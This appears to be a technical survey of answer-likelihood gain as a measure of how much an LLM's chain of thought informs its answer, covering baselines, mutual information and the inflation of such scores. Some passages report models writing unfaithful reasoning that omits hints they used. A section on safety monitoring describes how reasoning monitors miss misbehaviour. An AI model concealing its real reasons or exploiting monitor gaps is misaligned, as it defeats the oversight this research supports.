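# Measuring how much a chain of reasoning informs a model's answer, and controlling for superficial inflation

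## What is measured, and what can inflate it

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Models answer many questions more accurately when they do this, and developers now train "reasoning models" that do it routinely. But a model can write sensible steps that look like an explanation of its answer even when the answer came from something else, such as a hint in the question or a fact it could have recalled without any steps.

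One way to measure how much a chain of reasoning contributes to a model's answer is to compare the answer's probability with and without the reasoning. The difference between the two log probabilities is the answer-likelihood gain. It takes little compute and works for any question with a fixed answer. The main difficulty in using it is superficial inflation, because the gain also rises for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning.

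### Tokens, probabilities and nats

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces the reasoning first and then the answer, so the model computes the answer from text that includes its own reasoning. Influence runs only from earlier text to later text, because each step can use only the prompt and the steps before it (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*).

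Take a shop that has 7 boxes of 12 pens and sells 9 pens. How many pens are left? A model writes: "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. The answer is 75." Suppose that the answer 75 has probability 0.20 when the model must answer straight after the question, and 0.98 when it has the reasoning. (These numbers are invented, and so are all later numbers about the pens.)

Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of such a probability, called the log-probability. It is 0 for an answer with probability 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Here it rises from −1.61 without the reasoning to −0.02 with it, a gain of ln(0.98/0.20) = 1.59 nats. Each nat gained multiplies the probability by about 2.72, so this gain multiplies it by 4.9.

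Logarithms are convenient because most answers take several tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the model splits 75 into "7" and "5", with probabilities 0.25 and 0.80, the product is 0.20, and the log-probabilities add up to −1.39 − 0.22 = −1.61. For long answers the product becomes tiny, which is why log-probabilities are more practical, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). For example, an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion but a log-probability of about −21.

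### Scoring an answer the model did not write

One could estimate the 0.20 by sampling a hundred answers and counting how many are 75. About 20 would be, give or take 4, but an answer with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear. Teacher forcing gives the probability directly. The experimenter places the chosen answer in the input, after the question and any reasoning, and runs the model once over the whole text. The model computes next-token probabilities at every position, just as it does when it writes, so the experimenter can read off the probability of "7" where the answer starts, and then of "5" after "7". Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that this takes a single pass, without sampling an answer.

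*GeneralThinker* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It keeps everything the model wrote before the box holding its final answer, replaces that answer with the reference answer, feeds the altered text back to the model and sums the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* that teacher forcing keeps the scored answer identical across different chains of thought, so only the text before it varies.

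The experimenter still has to choose which answer to score. Wang and colleagues insist on the reference answer, because scoring the model's own answer would measure agreement with its prediction rather than progress towards the correct answer. That is sensible for training, but testing whether a model needed its reasoning to reach a wrong answer requires scoring that wrong answer.

### Four questions about the same text

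People discussing whether reasoning "works" often conflate four questions: whether the text raises accuracy, whether it is correct, whether it informs the answer, and whether it reports the process that produced the answer (faithfulness). A text can have any one of these properties and lack another.

To measure the effect on accuracy, the experimenter runs the model on a set of problems with and without a chain of thought and counts the right answers. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three kinds of puzzle that they chose because the gap in accuracy was large. The model solved 15 to 18% of them without reasoning and 92.5 to 100% with it. Writing a chain therefore helps on these puzzles, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the content of the chain matters. The same team trained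 another model on examples in which the reasoning belonged to a different puzzle, such as a question about a string of zeros and ones paired with a calculation of dates. The trained model could still give correct answers after irrelevant text, although the team found it hard to keep its accuracy high.

Accuracy can also stay nearly unchanged despite an answer-likelihood gain. If reasoning raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0049, the gain is again 1.59 nats, but the model still almost never gives that answer.

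The correctness of a reasoning step depends only on its text, so a step can be correct without affecting the model's answer. Suppose the pen question ends with "the answer is 75". The probability of 75 is then close to 1 before the model writes any reasoning, and the correct equations 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 9 = 75 add almost nothing. Liu and colleagues built this case too, by training a model to write the usual reasoning for questions that already contained the answer. Incorrect reasoning can strongly inform the answer while making the model less accurate. For example, the text "7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 9 = 65. The answer is 65" might raise the probability of 65 from 0.02 to 0.95.

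For this score, reasoning is informative when its content changes the probability of the answer. Sound reasoning before a correct answer can be uninformative because the question is easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that easy datasets should contain fewer influential steps, since the reasoning there is largely superfluous. The paper also reports a test in which a cue in the prompt suggested an answer. The model gave the suggested answer in 37% of the examples without the cue and 95% with it. When the cue was present, most of the reasoning steps had no effect on the answer.

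A text can also inform the answer and still be unfaithful. If the pen question included a remark that a professor guessed 65, the model might write a false but persuasive calculation that ends in 65 and never mention the professor. Anyone who read the calculation would expect 65, so the text would be informative, but it would omit the reason the model chose that answer. Models often leave out such hints. In tests by the AI company Anthropic in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. But failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful. The same article describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models,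 more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, counted how often correctness and faithfulness diverge. Two experts labelled chains of thought from four models, relying on visible signs such as skipped steps because nobody can observe a model's internal process directly. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers, meaning that in those 189 cases the text showed how the model went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Lei used a different method, based on the model's own probabilities, and also found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

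The evidence suggests that informativeness is a poor proxy for faithfulness. Shen and colleagues used a score based on information gain to detect unfaithful chains, testing it on two open models and four datasets. Measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the score beat random guessing in only three of the eight model-dataset pairings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. When the researchers blocked access to the reasoning, answers shifted less for the model that acknowledged the hint more often. If a large shift were a sign of faithfulness, that model's answers should have shifted more.

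Jia and colleagues split faithfulness into three properties, which partly explains the problem. The reasoning should be enough to predict the answer (sufficiency), it should include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and changing it should change the answer (necessity). None of these properties implies the others. Reasoning that leaves out the professor's guess is incomplete if the guess influenced the answer, and comparing the model's answers with and without the reasoning can easily miss that.

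### Why reasoning helps at all

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, name two competing hypotheses for why reasoning helps. The semantic-trace hypothesis is that it helps because of what it contains. Once 84 is on the page, the model only has to subtract 9. The forward-pass-computation hypothesis is that it helps because every token brings more computation. One run of the model, a forward pass, does a limited amount of work, and a model that writes twenty more tokens before its answer gets twenty more runs, each of which can draw on results from the earlier ones.

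In the pens example, replacing the equations with a row of dots of the same length should destroy most of the gain if the gain comes from content, but little of it if the gain comes from computation. Wang and Reid cite 2024 experiments by Jin and colleagues that offer some support for the computation account, since even incorrect worked examples in the prompt could improve performance if they were long enough. Wang and Reid's own results mostly support the content account. Where wordier reasoning raised accuracy, filler of the same length recovered none of the improvement. They conclude that neither account alone fully explains the data.

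### What inflates the score

A high gain is therefore ambiguous, because five things commonly inflate it. Length can raise it, because a longer text gives the model more computation before the answer, whatever the text contains. Fluency can raise it, because smooth text in the expected style may make a confident answer more likely even if the argument is empty. Filler such as dots or counting can raise it in models that have learned to compute while producing filler. A restated answer raises it because the model can copy the answer. After "The answer is 75", the model can give 75 a probability of 0.98 without understanding the multiplication. A weak comparison condition raises the gain by making the baseline probability artificially low.

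The last of these is easy to overlook because it doesn't come from the reasoning itself. Liu and colleagues warn that removing the chain of thought, or replacing it with random text, may give some models input far from anything in their training. If a model that has always reasoned before answering does badly when it must answer at once, the 0.20 in the pen example may be low partly because of the unfamiliar format, and the 1.59 nats would then overstate what the two equations contribute.

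### Who uses these measurements

Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, want to know which parts of a chain of thought affect the answer.

People who work on safety have a more practical interest, because they read chains of thought, or have other models read them, for signs of intended misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that this monitoring can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend using it alongside other safeguards but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Access to the reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Exame, a monitoring model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only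 the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The documentation gives neither the number of records nor a cause, so the result is weak evidence about monitoring outside that test.

If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write may not show how it did the task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore uses a model's performance without written reasoning as one rough indicator of how hard the model will be to monitor, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more capable.

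Some researchers use the measurement as a training reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reward a chain of thought according to the log-probability the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning, which also works for proofs and other long answers that no program can check. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much one reveals about the other, to make the reasoning more useful to monitors. Inflation does the most damage here because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and restating the answer may raise it as much as a useful step does.

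## The basic score: how much reasoning raises the answer's probability

Let q stand for the question, z for the reasoning and a for the target answer. The answer-likelihood gain is

gain = log p(a|q,z) − log r(a|q)

where p(a|q,z) is the probability that the reader gives the answer after the question and the reasoning, and r(a|q) is the answer's probability in the comparison condition. Often r comes from the same model answering straight after the question, as it did for the pens.

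The gain has an upper limit that depends only on r. Since p can't exceed 1, an answer that starts at 0.20 can gain at most 1.61 nats, and one that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.11. A low score may therefore only mean that the question was easy. The gain has no lower limit. Reasoning that lowers an answer's probability from 0.20 to one in a million scores −12.2 nats, so a few such chains can dominate an average.

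### The link to mutual information

The gain closely resembles pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing that one event occurred changes the probability of another. For a chain of thought and an answer, the pointwise mutual information is log p(a|q,z) − log m(a|q), where m(a|q) is the answer's probability averaged over all the chains the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Suppose half of the model's chains for the pen question are sound and give 75 a probability of 0.98, while the other half contain an error and give it 0.02. Then m is 0.50, and a sound chain has a pointwise mutual information of log(0.98/0.50) = 0.67 nats with the answer 75.

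Averaging this quantity over the chains and answers the model samples gives the conditional mutual information, I(A;Z|q). It measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the model's answer, on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of −log probability over the possible answers. If all answers other than 75 count as one alternative, the entropy is 0.693 nats before reading the chain and 0.098 nats after, so the mutual information is 0.595 nats.

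The gain equals the pointwise mutual information only if r equals m. In practice they differ, because r usually comes from a model that writes no chain at all, whereas m averages over the chains it does write. Adding and subtracting log m(a|q) shows what the difference does:

gain = [log p(a|q,z) − log m(a|q)] + [log m(a|q) − log r(a|q)]

Let the model sample a chain, then an answer, and average over many such draws. The left bracket averages to I(A;Z|q). The right bracket doesn't contain the chain, and the sampled answers follow m, so it averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(m‖r). This is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Hence

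expected gain = I(A;Z|q) + KL(m‖r)

For the half-sound, half-faulty chains this comes to 0.595 + 0.223 = 0.818 nats.

Now suppose the model writes the same row of twenty dots before every answer. The dots never vary, so their mutual information with the answer is zero. But if they raise the probability of the answer 75 from 0.20 to 0.60, the divergence and the expected gain are both 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) = 0.38 nats. The gain is the same whether the dots helped the model or the baseline was artificially low.

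The divergence can include gains from useful reasoning, so subtracting it from the score as inflation would be a mistake. For example, if a model writes the same two correct equations every time, its chains don't vary, so the mutual information is again zero. The divergence then accounts for the whole gain, even though the gain came from the equations' content. Distinguishing this case from the dots takes a further experiment, such as replacing the equations with dots.

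Published derivations sometimes omit the divergence. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) scores a hidden reasoning trace by how much it raises the likelihood of a target image, and equates the expected gain over the context alone with conditional mutual information. The two are equal only if the model's likelihood given the context alone matches its average likelihood over all traces, which isn't guaranteed when the model runs without a trace.

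Liu, Zhang and Lei use a different baseline, a version of the model in which no step depends on earlier reasoning. The model's divergence from this baseline splits entirely into mutual-information terms. These terms separate a step's dependence on the earlier steps that support its meaning from its dependence on anything else. They also separate steps that lead to the answer from steps that don't. The total includes both kinds of step, so it can be high because of reasoning that the answer never uses.

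### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information with the reference answer doesn't capture how reasoning helps. The model writes its reasoning from the question and some random draws, without seeing the reference answer, so once the question is known, the reasoning can't carry any further Shannon information about the correct answer. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with something else. The pen question already determines the answer, 75, so a reader with unlimited computing power would need no chain of reasoning, but "84 − 9" makes the answer easier to find for a reader with limited computing power.

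Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that captures this. They start from a predictive family V, meaning the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor f turns an input x, or no input, into a probability distribution over the outcome y. Their definitions are:

- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor in V achieves when it receives X.
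- H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average that any predictor in V achieves when it receives nothing.
- The V-information from X to Y is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible function, but when V is smaller, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues use the example of a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. Anyone with infinite computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a predictor built to read ordinary language gets almost no information from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one. Similarly, a chain of thought can turn a question the reader can't answer immediately into one it can.

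Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that nothing is violated, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and V-information is a different quantity that doesn't obey it.

V-information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, if the family isn't too complex and the log-probabilities stay within bounds. To score written explanations, *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) and *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) train one predictor with the explanation and another without it, and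 take the difference in log-probability.

V-information uses the best predictor in the family for each condition, whereas the ordinary answer-likelihood gain uses a fixed language model that nobody has optimised for either. V-information is never negative because Xu and colleagues also require "optional ignorance", which means that an observer must always be able to make the same prediction as if it had never received the input. A language model has no such option, so irrelevant or misleading reasoning can make its predictions worse on average. Even with trained predictors, values for single examples can fall below zero. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a negative value indicates that the model would have done better by ignoring the input.

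*CASE* (2026) restates the bound that the true entropy of the answers, plus the average log-probability that any predictor gives them after the reasoning, is at most the mutual information between reasoning and answer. A weak predictor can therefore only understate this information, provided that the baseline is the true entropy. The gain instead uses the log-probability that a model gives the answers without reasoning as its baseline. If that model predicts the answers badly, the gain can exceed the mutual information.

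### The model's own answer or the reference answer

When the model samples its answer after reasoning, the expected gain is never negative, whether for a single chain or averaged over chains, because the model mostly picks answers that the chain has made likely. This holds even if the chain is wrong. Suppose the faulty pen calculation, which raised the probability of 65 from 0.02 to 0.95, also lowers that of 75 from 0.20 to 0.03. If the model answers 65, its answer gains 3.86 nats, while the reference answer, 75, loses 1.90.

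Confident errors are common enough to matter in practice. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, interrupted models mid-reasoning and asked for an answer. When the early answer was wrong, the model had often concentrated its probability on that answer. A high own-answer gain is therefore good evidence that the text influenced the model's answer, but poor evidence that it shifted the model toward the correct one.

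When the target is the reference answer, the expected gain can be positive or negative. *RLP* (2025) proves that, for a model that writes a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, the expected gain equals the drop in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average −log probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A thought that makes these predictions worse raises the cross-entropy, so the gain is negative.

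*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) scores the answer that the reasoning supports, as determined by a vote of four other language models. This distinguishes a model that answers 65 after reasoning toward 65 from one that answers 75 after the same reasoning, but it makes the score depend on the four models interpreting the reasoning correctly.

### The order of logs and averages

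A model usually writes a different chain each time, so an experimenter samples several and combines the results. Averaging the probabilities before or after taking logarithms can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the model gives 75, the answer to the pen question, a probability of 0.20 without reasoning, 0.98 after one chain and 0.02 after another. The average probability with reasoning is 0.50, so reasoning appears to help. Averaging the logarithms instead gives the equivalent of a probability of 0.14, so reasoning appears to hurt.

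Averaging the log-probabilities gives (−0.02 − 3.91)/2 = −1.97, which is 0.36 nats below the baseline of −1.61, so reasoning appears to make the answer less likely. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.50, whose log is −0.69, a gain of 0.92 nats over the baseline. The mean of the logs can never exceed the log of the mean, and the gap widens as the chains' probabilities move further apart.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The log of the mean reflects the chance that a model picking one of its chains at random answers 75, which rises here from 0.20 to 0.50. The mean of the logs reflects how individual chains score, and the faulty chain lowers it sharply by nearly ruling out the right answer. Neither matches the expected gain of the model's own answers, which is 0.82 nats for the same two chains.

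Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a real example of the reversal. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to reason about MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded it for the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. The average log-probability per answer token was −1.08 with one chain per problem, and −0.77 when they averaged the answer's probability over 32 chains before taking the log. A model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning scored −0.97, so reasoning looks harmful with one chain and helpful with 32. The same reward produced a reversal in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and in the fourth the one-chain figure was almost level with the model that didn't reason. These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they aren't gains in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same. Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that estimates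 from a limited number of chains, even 32, understate the log of the true mean.

### Reading the probability from the model

Obtaining p and r from a real model involves several choices that can change the result. Carlon and colleagues document theirs in unusual detail. They tested five open models, three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice. They cut each chain at a chosen length, added a short closing text and read the probabilities of the answer letters in one pass.

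The main measurements used the exact tokens the model had generated. A simpler method is to save the reasoning as text and convert it back into tokens later, but the conversion doesn't always restore the original sequence. A model that wrote "75" as "7" and "5" might receive it back as one token. The text would look the same, but the model would compute its probabilities from a different input.

One answer can also have several spellings. The letter B with a space before it is usually a different token from B without one, and the model divides the answer's probability between them. Carlon and colleagues added up the probabilities of all one-token spellings of each letter. Without this step, a chain that only shifted probability from one spelling of a letter to another would appear to change the model's answer.

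They also reported the total probability on valid options. Suppose that a model without reasoning gives the letter A a probability of 0.03 and the other letters 0.02 together, with most of the rest on words such as "Let". Dividing by the total of 0.05 gives A a rescaled probability of 0.60. After reasoning, A has 0.588 and the other letters 0.392, and dividing by the total of 0.98 gives 0.60 again. The rescaled probabilities show no gain, while the raw ones show a gain of 2.98 nats, all of it because the model became more likely to answer with a letter. Publishing the total alongside the rescaled probabilities lets a reader distinguish this kind of change from a shift in probability among the options.

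Carlon and colleagues checked their readout by replaying completed chains, and the highest-scoring letter matched the model's original answer in 98.3 to 100% of cases. They also ran a scripted test in which the questions contained no clue to the answer and the text stated it either at once or only after 64 tokens. When they cut the text at 64 tokens, accuracy was 100% for the early statement and 25%, which is chance among four options, for the late one. The readout thus recovers answers present in the text, including those that the reasoning simply states.

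Accuracy also depended on whether the chain came from the same question. Replacing a chain with one of the same length from another question cut accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffled and random tokens reduced accuracy less than this coherent but irrelevant reasoning did, which suggests that some of the loss came from the irrelevant reasoning misleading the model.

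### Entropy as a substitute for likelihood

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested whether a model's predictions become more certain as it reads more of a solution. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to 4,986 MATH problems in seven subjects, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read them. After each step, Guo supplied the reference answer by teacher forcing and averaged the entropy of Qwen3-8B's next-token distribution over the answer's tokens. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it falls when the predictions become more certain, even if they favor a wrong token.

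In all seven subjects, entropy fell steadily over the steps of chains that ended in correct answers, and it fell faster and stayed lower than in incorrect chains. In incorrect chains, entropy stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects and often fell in the easier ones. Incorrect chains were also longer. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,306 tokens in algebra, where its accuracy was 95%, and 1,930 in precalculus, where it was 63%.

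*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reasoning to inform a model's answers. In solutions written by people, the early steps carry information about the answer. A model trained to imitate these solutions approximates their joint distribution of steps and answers. The paper proves that if the approximation is close enough, the model's early steps also carry information about the answer.

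However, in Guo's appendix, cross-entropy for the chains by Qwen2.5-32B levelled off as the reasoning went on and didn't consistently separate correct from incorrect chains. Tracking cross-entropy here amounts to tracking the log-probability of the reference answer, which the answer-likelihood gain also uses. The reader often gave the correct answer a higher probability after incorrect reasoning.

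This weakens the case for using raw likelihood to pick out good chains, but it doesn't show whether the gain can do so. Correct and incorrect chains come largely from different problems, and some answers are easier to predict than others whatever the reasoning. The gain subtracts each problem's starting value, which the averaged curves don't do. The entropy result has a similar weakness, since harder problems may leave the reader uncertain for reasons unrelated to the chain. Teacher forcing may add to the difference, because after a wrong chain the reader has to continue an answer to which it gave low probability. Guo also defines the utility of reasoning as its Shannon mutual information with the correct answer, but this is zero for reasoning that the model generates from the question alone, and the study actually measures one reader's uncertainty.

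### Prior belief and the gain

Wan and colleagues used the gain to study how a model's initial belief affects its use of reasoning. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on five multiple-choice datasets and a version of one of them that supplied the relevant facts. They call the gain informativeness and define it as log P(a|q,z) − log P(a|q), where a is the answer that the reasoning supports. To compute it, they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, which states the conclusion, averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, and rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to 1. They measured the strength of the initial belief by the entropy of the options without reasoning, with low entropy meaning a strong belief.

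Reasoning helped most in mathematics. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 34.3% for Mistral-7B and from 24.4 to 52.8% for OLMo2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.0%. Mistral-7B had the strongest beliefs on nearly every dataset.

Informativeness was higher on questions where the model started out unsure. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But part of the correlation follows from the formula, because reasoning can barely raise the probability of an answer the model is already confident in. Their cross-model experiment avoids this problem. They selected questions where one model's direct answer conflicted with another model's reasoning, kept only reasoning they judged sufficient to answer the question, and counted how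 often the first model switched to the answer the reasoning supported.

| Dataset | Reader | Writer | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

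In every row, the reader followed the reasoning less often when its own belief was stronger. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the percentages measure agreement with the reasoning, and a confident reader may have been right not to follow it. But it means the same text can have very different effects on two readers, or on one reader across questions. Wan and colleagues also found high gains that were still too small to overturn a confident wrong answer.

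## What the score is compared with, and which model reads the reasoning

The answer-likelihood gain depends as much on the comparison condition as on the reasoning. Suppose 75, the answer to the pen question, has probability 0.98 after the two equations. Four common comparison conditions could then give very different gains:

| Comparison condition | Probability of 75 | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
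| Instruction to answer without reasoning | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| Empty reasoning block | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| The sentence "There are 75 pens left" | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning by an untrained copy of the model | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The baseline can be the model's score when it is told to answer without reasoning. Subtracting this score removes what the model can work out from the question alone, but the gain still includes every effect of adding the reasoning, including superficial ones.

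Using an empty reasoning block as the baseline subtracts the same thing without changing the instructions. Reasoning models write their chain between an opening and a closing marker, so the experimenter can create an empty block by placing the two markers side by side. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) tests this condition. However, the empty block may be an unfamiliar format that lowers the baseline.

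One baseline is a vacuous text, which restates the question and its answer in a single sentence. Since the baseline and the reasoning both contain the answer, merely stating it adds little or nothing to the score. But the baseline is usually shorter than the reasoning, so the gain can still include the effect of the extra computation that longer text allows. Filler of matching length would remove that effect.

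Subtracting the score obtained with reasoning from an untrained or frozen copy removes whatever the model's ordinary reasoning achieves, including most effects of length and format if the two chains of reasoning are similar. The difference measures the improvement due to training, so it can be zero even if the model could never answer without reasoning.

### REV and the vacuous explanation

Chen and colleagues developed REV in 2022 to score written explanations, or rationales. They tested it mainly on everyday-knowledge questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method has three steps:

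1. Build the vacuous rationale b. For everyday questions, a fine-tuned model merges the question and answer into a statement. "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For sentence pairs, a template states that one sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the other. A second model paraphrases the result so that the evaluators can't simply learn the template.
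2. Train two evaluators, g and g′, to predict the correct answer. Both start from T5 Large, an older language model. During training, g receives a human-written rationale together with b, while g′ receives only b.
3. For a new rationale r and answer y, compute REV = log g(y|r,b) − log g′(y|b).

This is V-information with b as the baseline. The score is positive if the rationale adds information to b that supports the answer, near zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. The answer y doesn't have to be correct.

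On ECQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Chen and colleagues compared REV with two older scores, LAS and RQ, which measure how much a rationale improves an evaluator's accuracy. Vacuous rationales scored high on both older measures and low on REV, which is constructed to score them low. On REV, human rationales averaged 0.79, and rationales from a model that had seen the correct answer averaged 0.78. Rationales that a model wrote after choosing its own answer scored 0.58, and those it wrote before choosing scored 0.56. Crowdworkers who judged 230 examples ranked these types in the same order, whereas LAS and RQ reversed the last two.

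REV also revealed poor data in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Even the human rationales averaged only 0.08, because most followed a template such as "A implies B" and gave no reason.

Chen and colleagues then scored chains of thought from two large models of the time, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their chains' average scores were 0.92 and 0.99, respectively. Scores were also similar for correct and incorrect answers, so the chains supported whatever answer the model gave.

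The ECQA scores suggest a problem with using REV with newer models. Since log g can't exceed 0, an average of 0.79 nats means that g′ gave the answer a geometric mean probability of at most 0.45, even though the vacuous sentence contained the answer. A current model would probably copy the answer from that sentence, as in the table above, so the rationale would add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues tried only one way to construct the vacuous text, and they note that the scores also vary with the evaluator's architecture.

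### Models that reason when told not to

A prompt that forbids reasoning works as a baseline only if the model obeys it. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They used two benchmarks each for yes/no, multiple-choice and free-text answers, and applied three measures to the visible response:

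- The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of responses that contain nothing but the answer.
- Question–Pre-answer Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the question and the text before the answer, as an embedding model computes it. It is zero if there is no such text.
- The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of responses with at least one visible step of reasoning about the question, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged this from the question and the text alone. Five human annotators agreed with it in 98.8% of cases on average.

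The table gives the Explicit Inference Rate with thinking switched off (or at its lowest setting), and with an added instruction to give the answer "directly without any reasoning". Models still reasoned, and did so more often when the answer format was more open.

| Answer format | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
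| Free text | 99.69% | 62.00% |

Both free-text benchmarks were mathematical, so the subject could have caused part of this trend. To check, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same multiple-choice questions as yes/no and free-text questions and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. It reasoned visibly in 36.90% of the yes/no versions, 86.95% of the multiple-choice versions and 90.14% of the free-text versions. Much of the difference therefore comes from the format, although the rate rose only slightly from multiple choice to free text.

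If an experimenter estimates the baseline by sampling answers, this visible reasoning makes the baseline too high and the gain too low. Teacher forcing avoids this error but can make the baseline too low and the gain too high, because a model that would normally begin with a calculation may give the bare answer a low probability.

In a related test, Lei and colleagues started the model's response with "The answer is" and an opened answer box, let the model continue, and scored the first answer in the box. Compared with only switching thinking off, this lowered average accuracy across four models from 83.85% to 74.66% on yes/no questions and from 83.78% to 32.76% on free-text questions. Losing the visible steps probably explains much of the free-text drop, but the forced opening may also have lowered accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Some responses still contained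 reasoning inside the box.

The problem partly comes from training one model to answer both with and without reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared such a hybrid with a model trained from the same base model to give only direct answers. In its no-thinking mode, the hybrid was more accurate but wrote much longer responses. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-thinking mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

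Further training can also shift the baseline. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the improvement from training in no-thinking mode to reasoning that leaks into that mode. A model's gain might therefore shrink during training because its "direct" answers now contain reasoning, rather than because it relies less on its chain. Some developers limit the length of direct answers to prevent this, according to *Thinking Leakage* (2026). A limit helps, but a short equation can still fit within it, so the experimenter also needs to check the baseline responses for reasoning.

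### The ceiling problem

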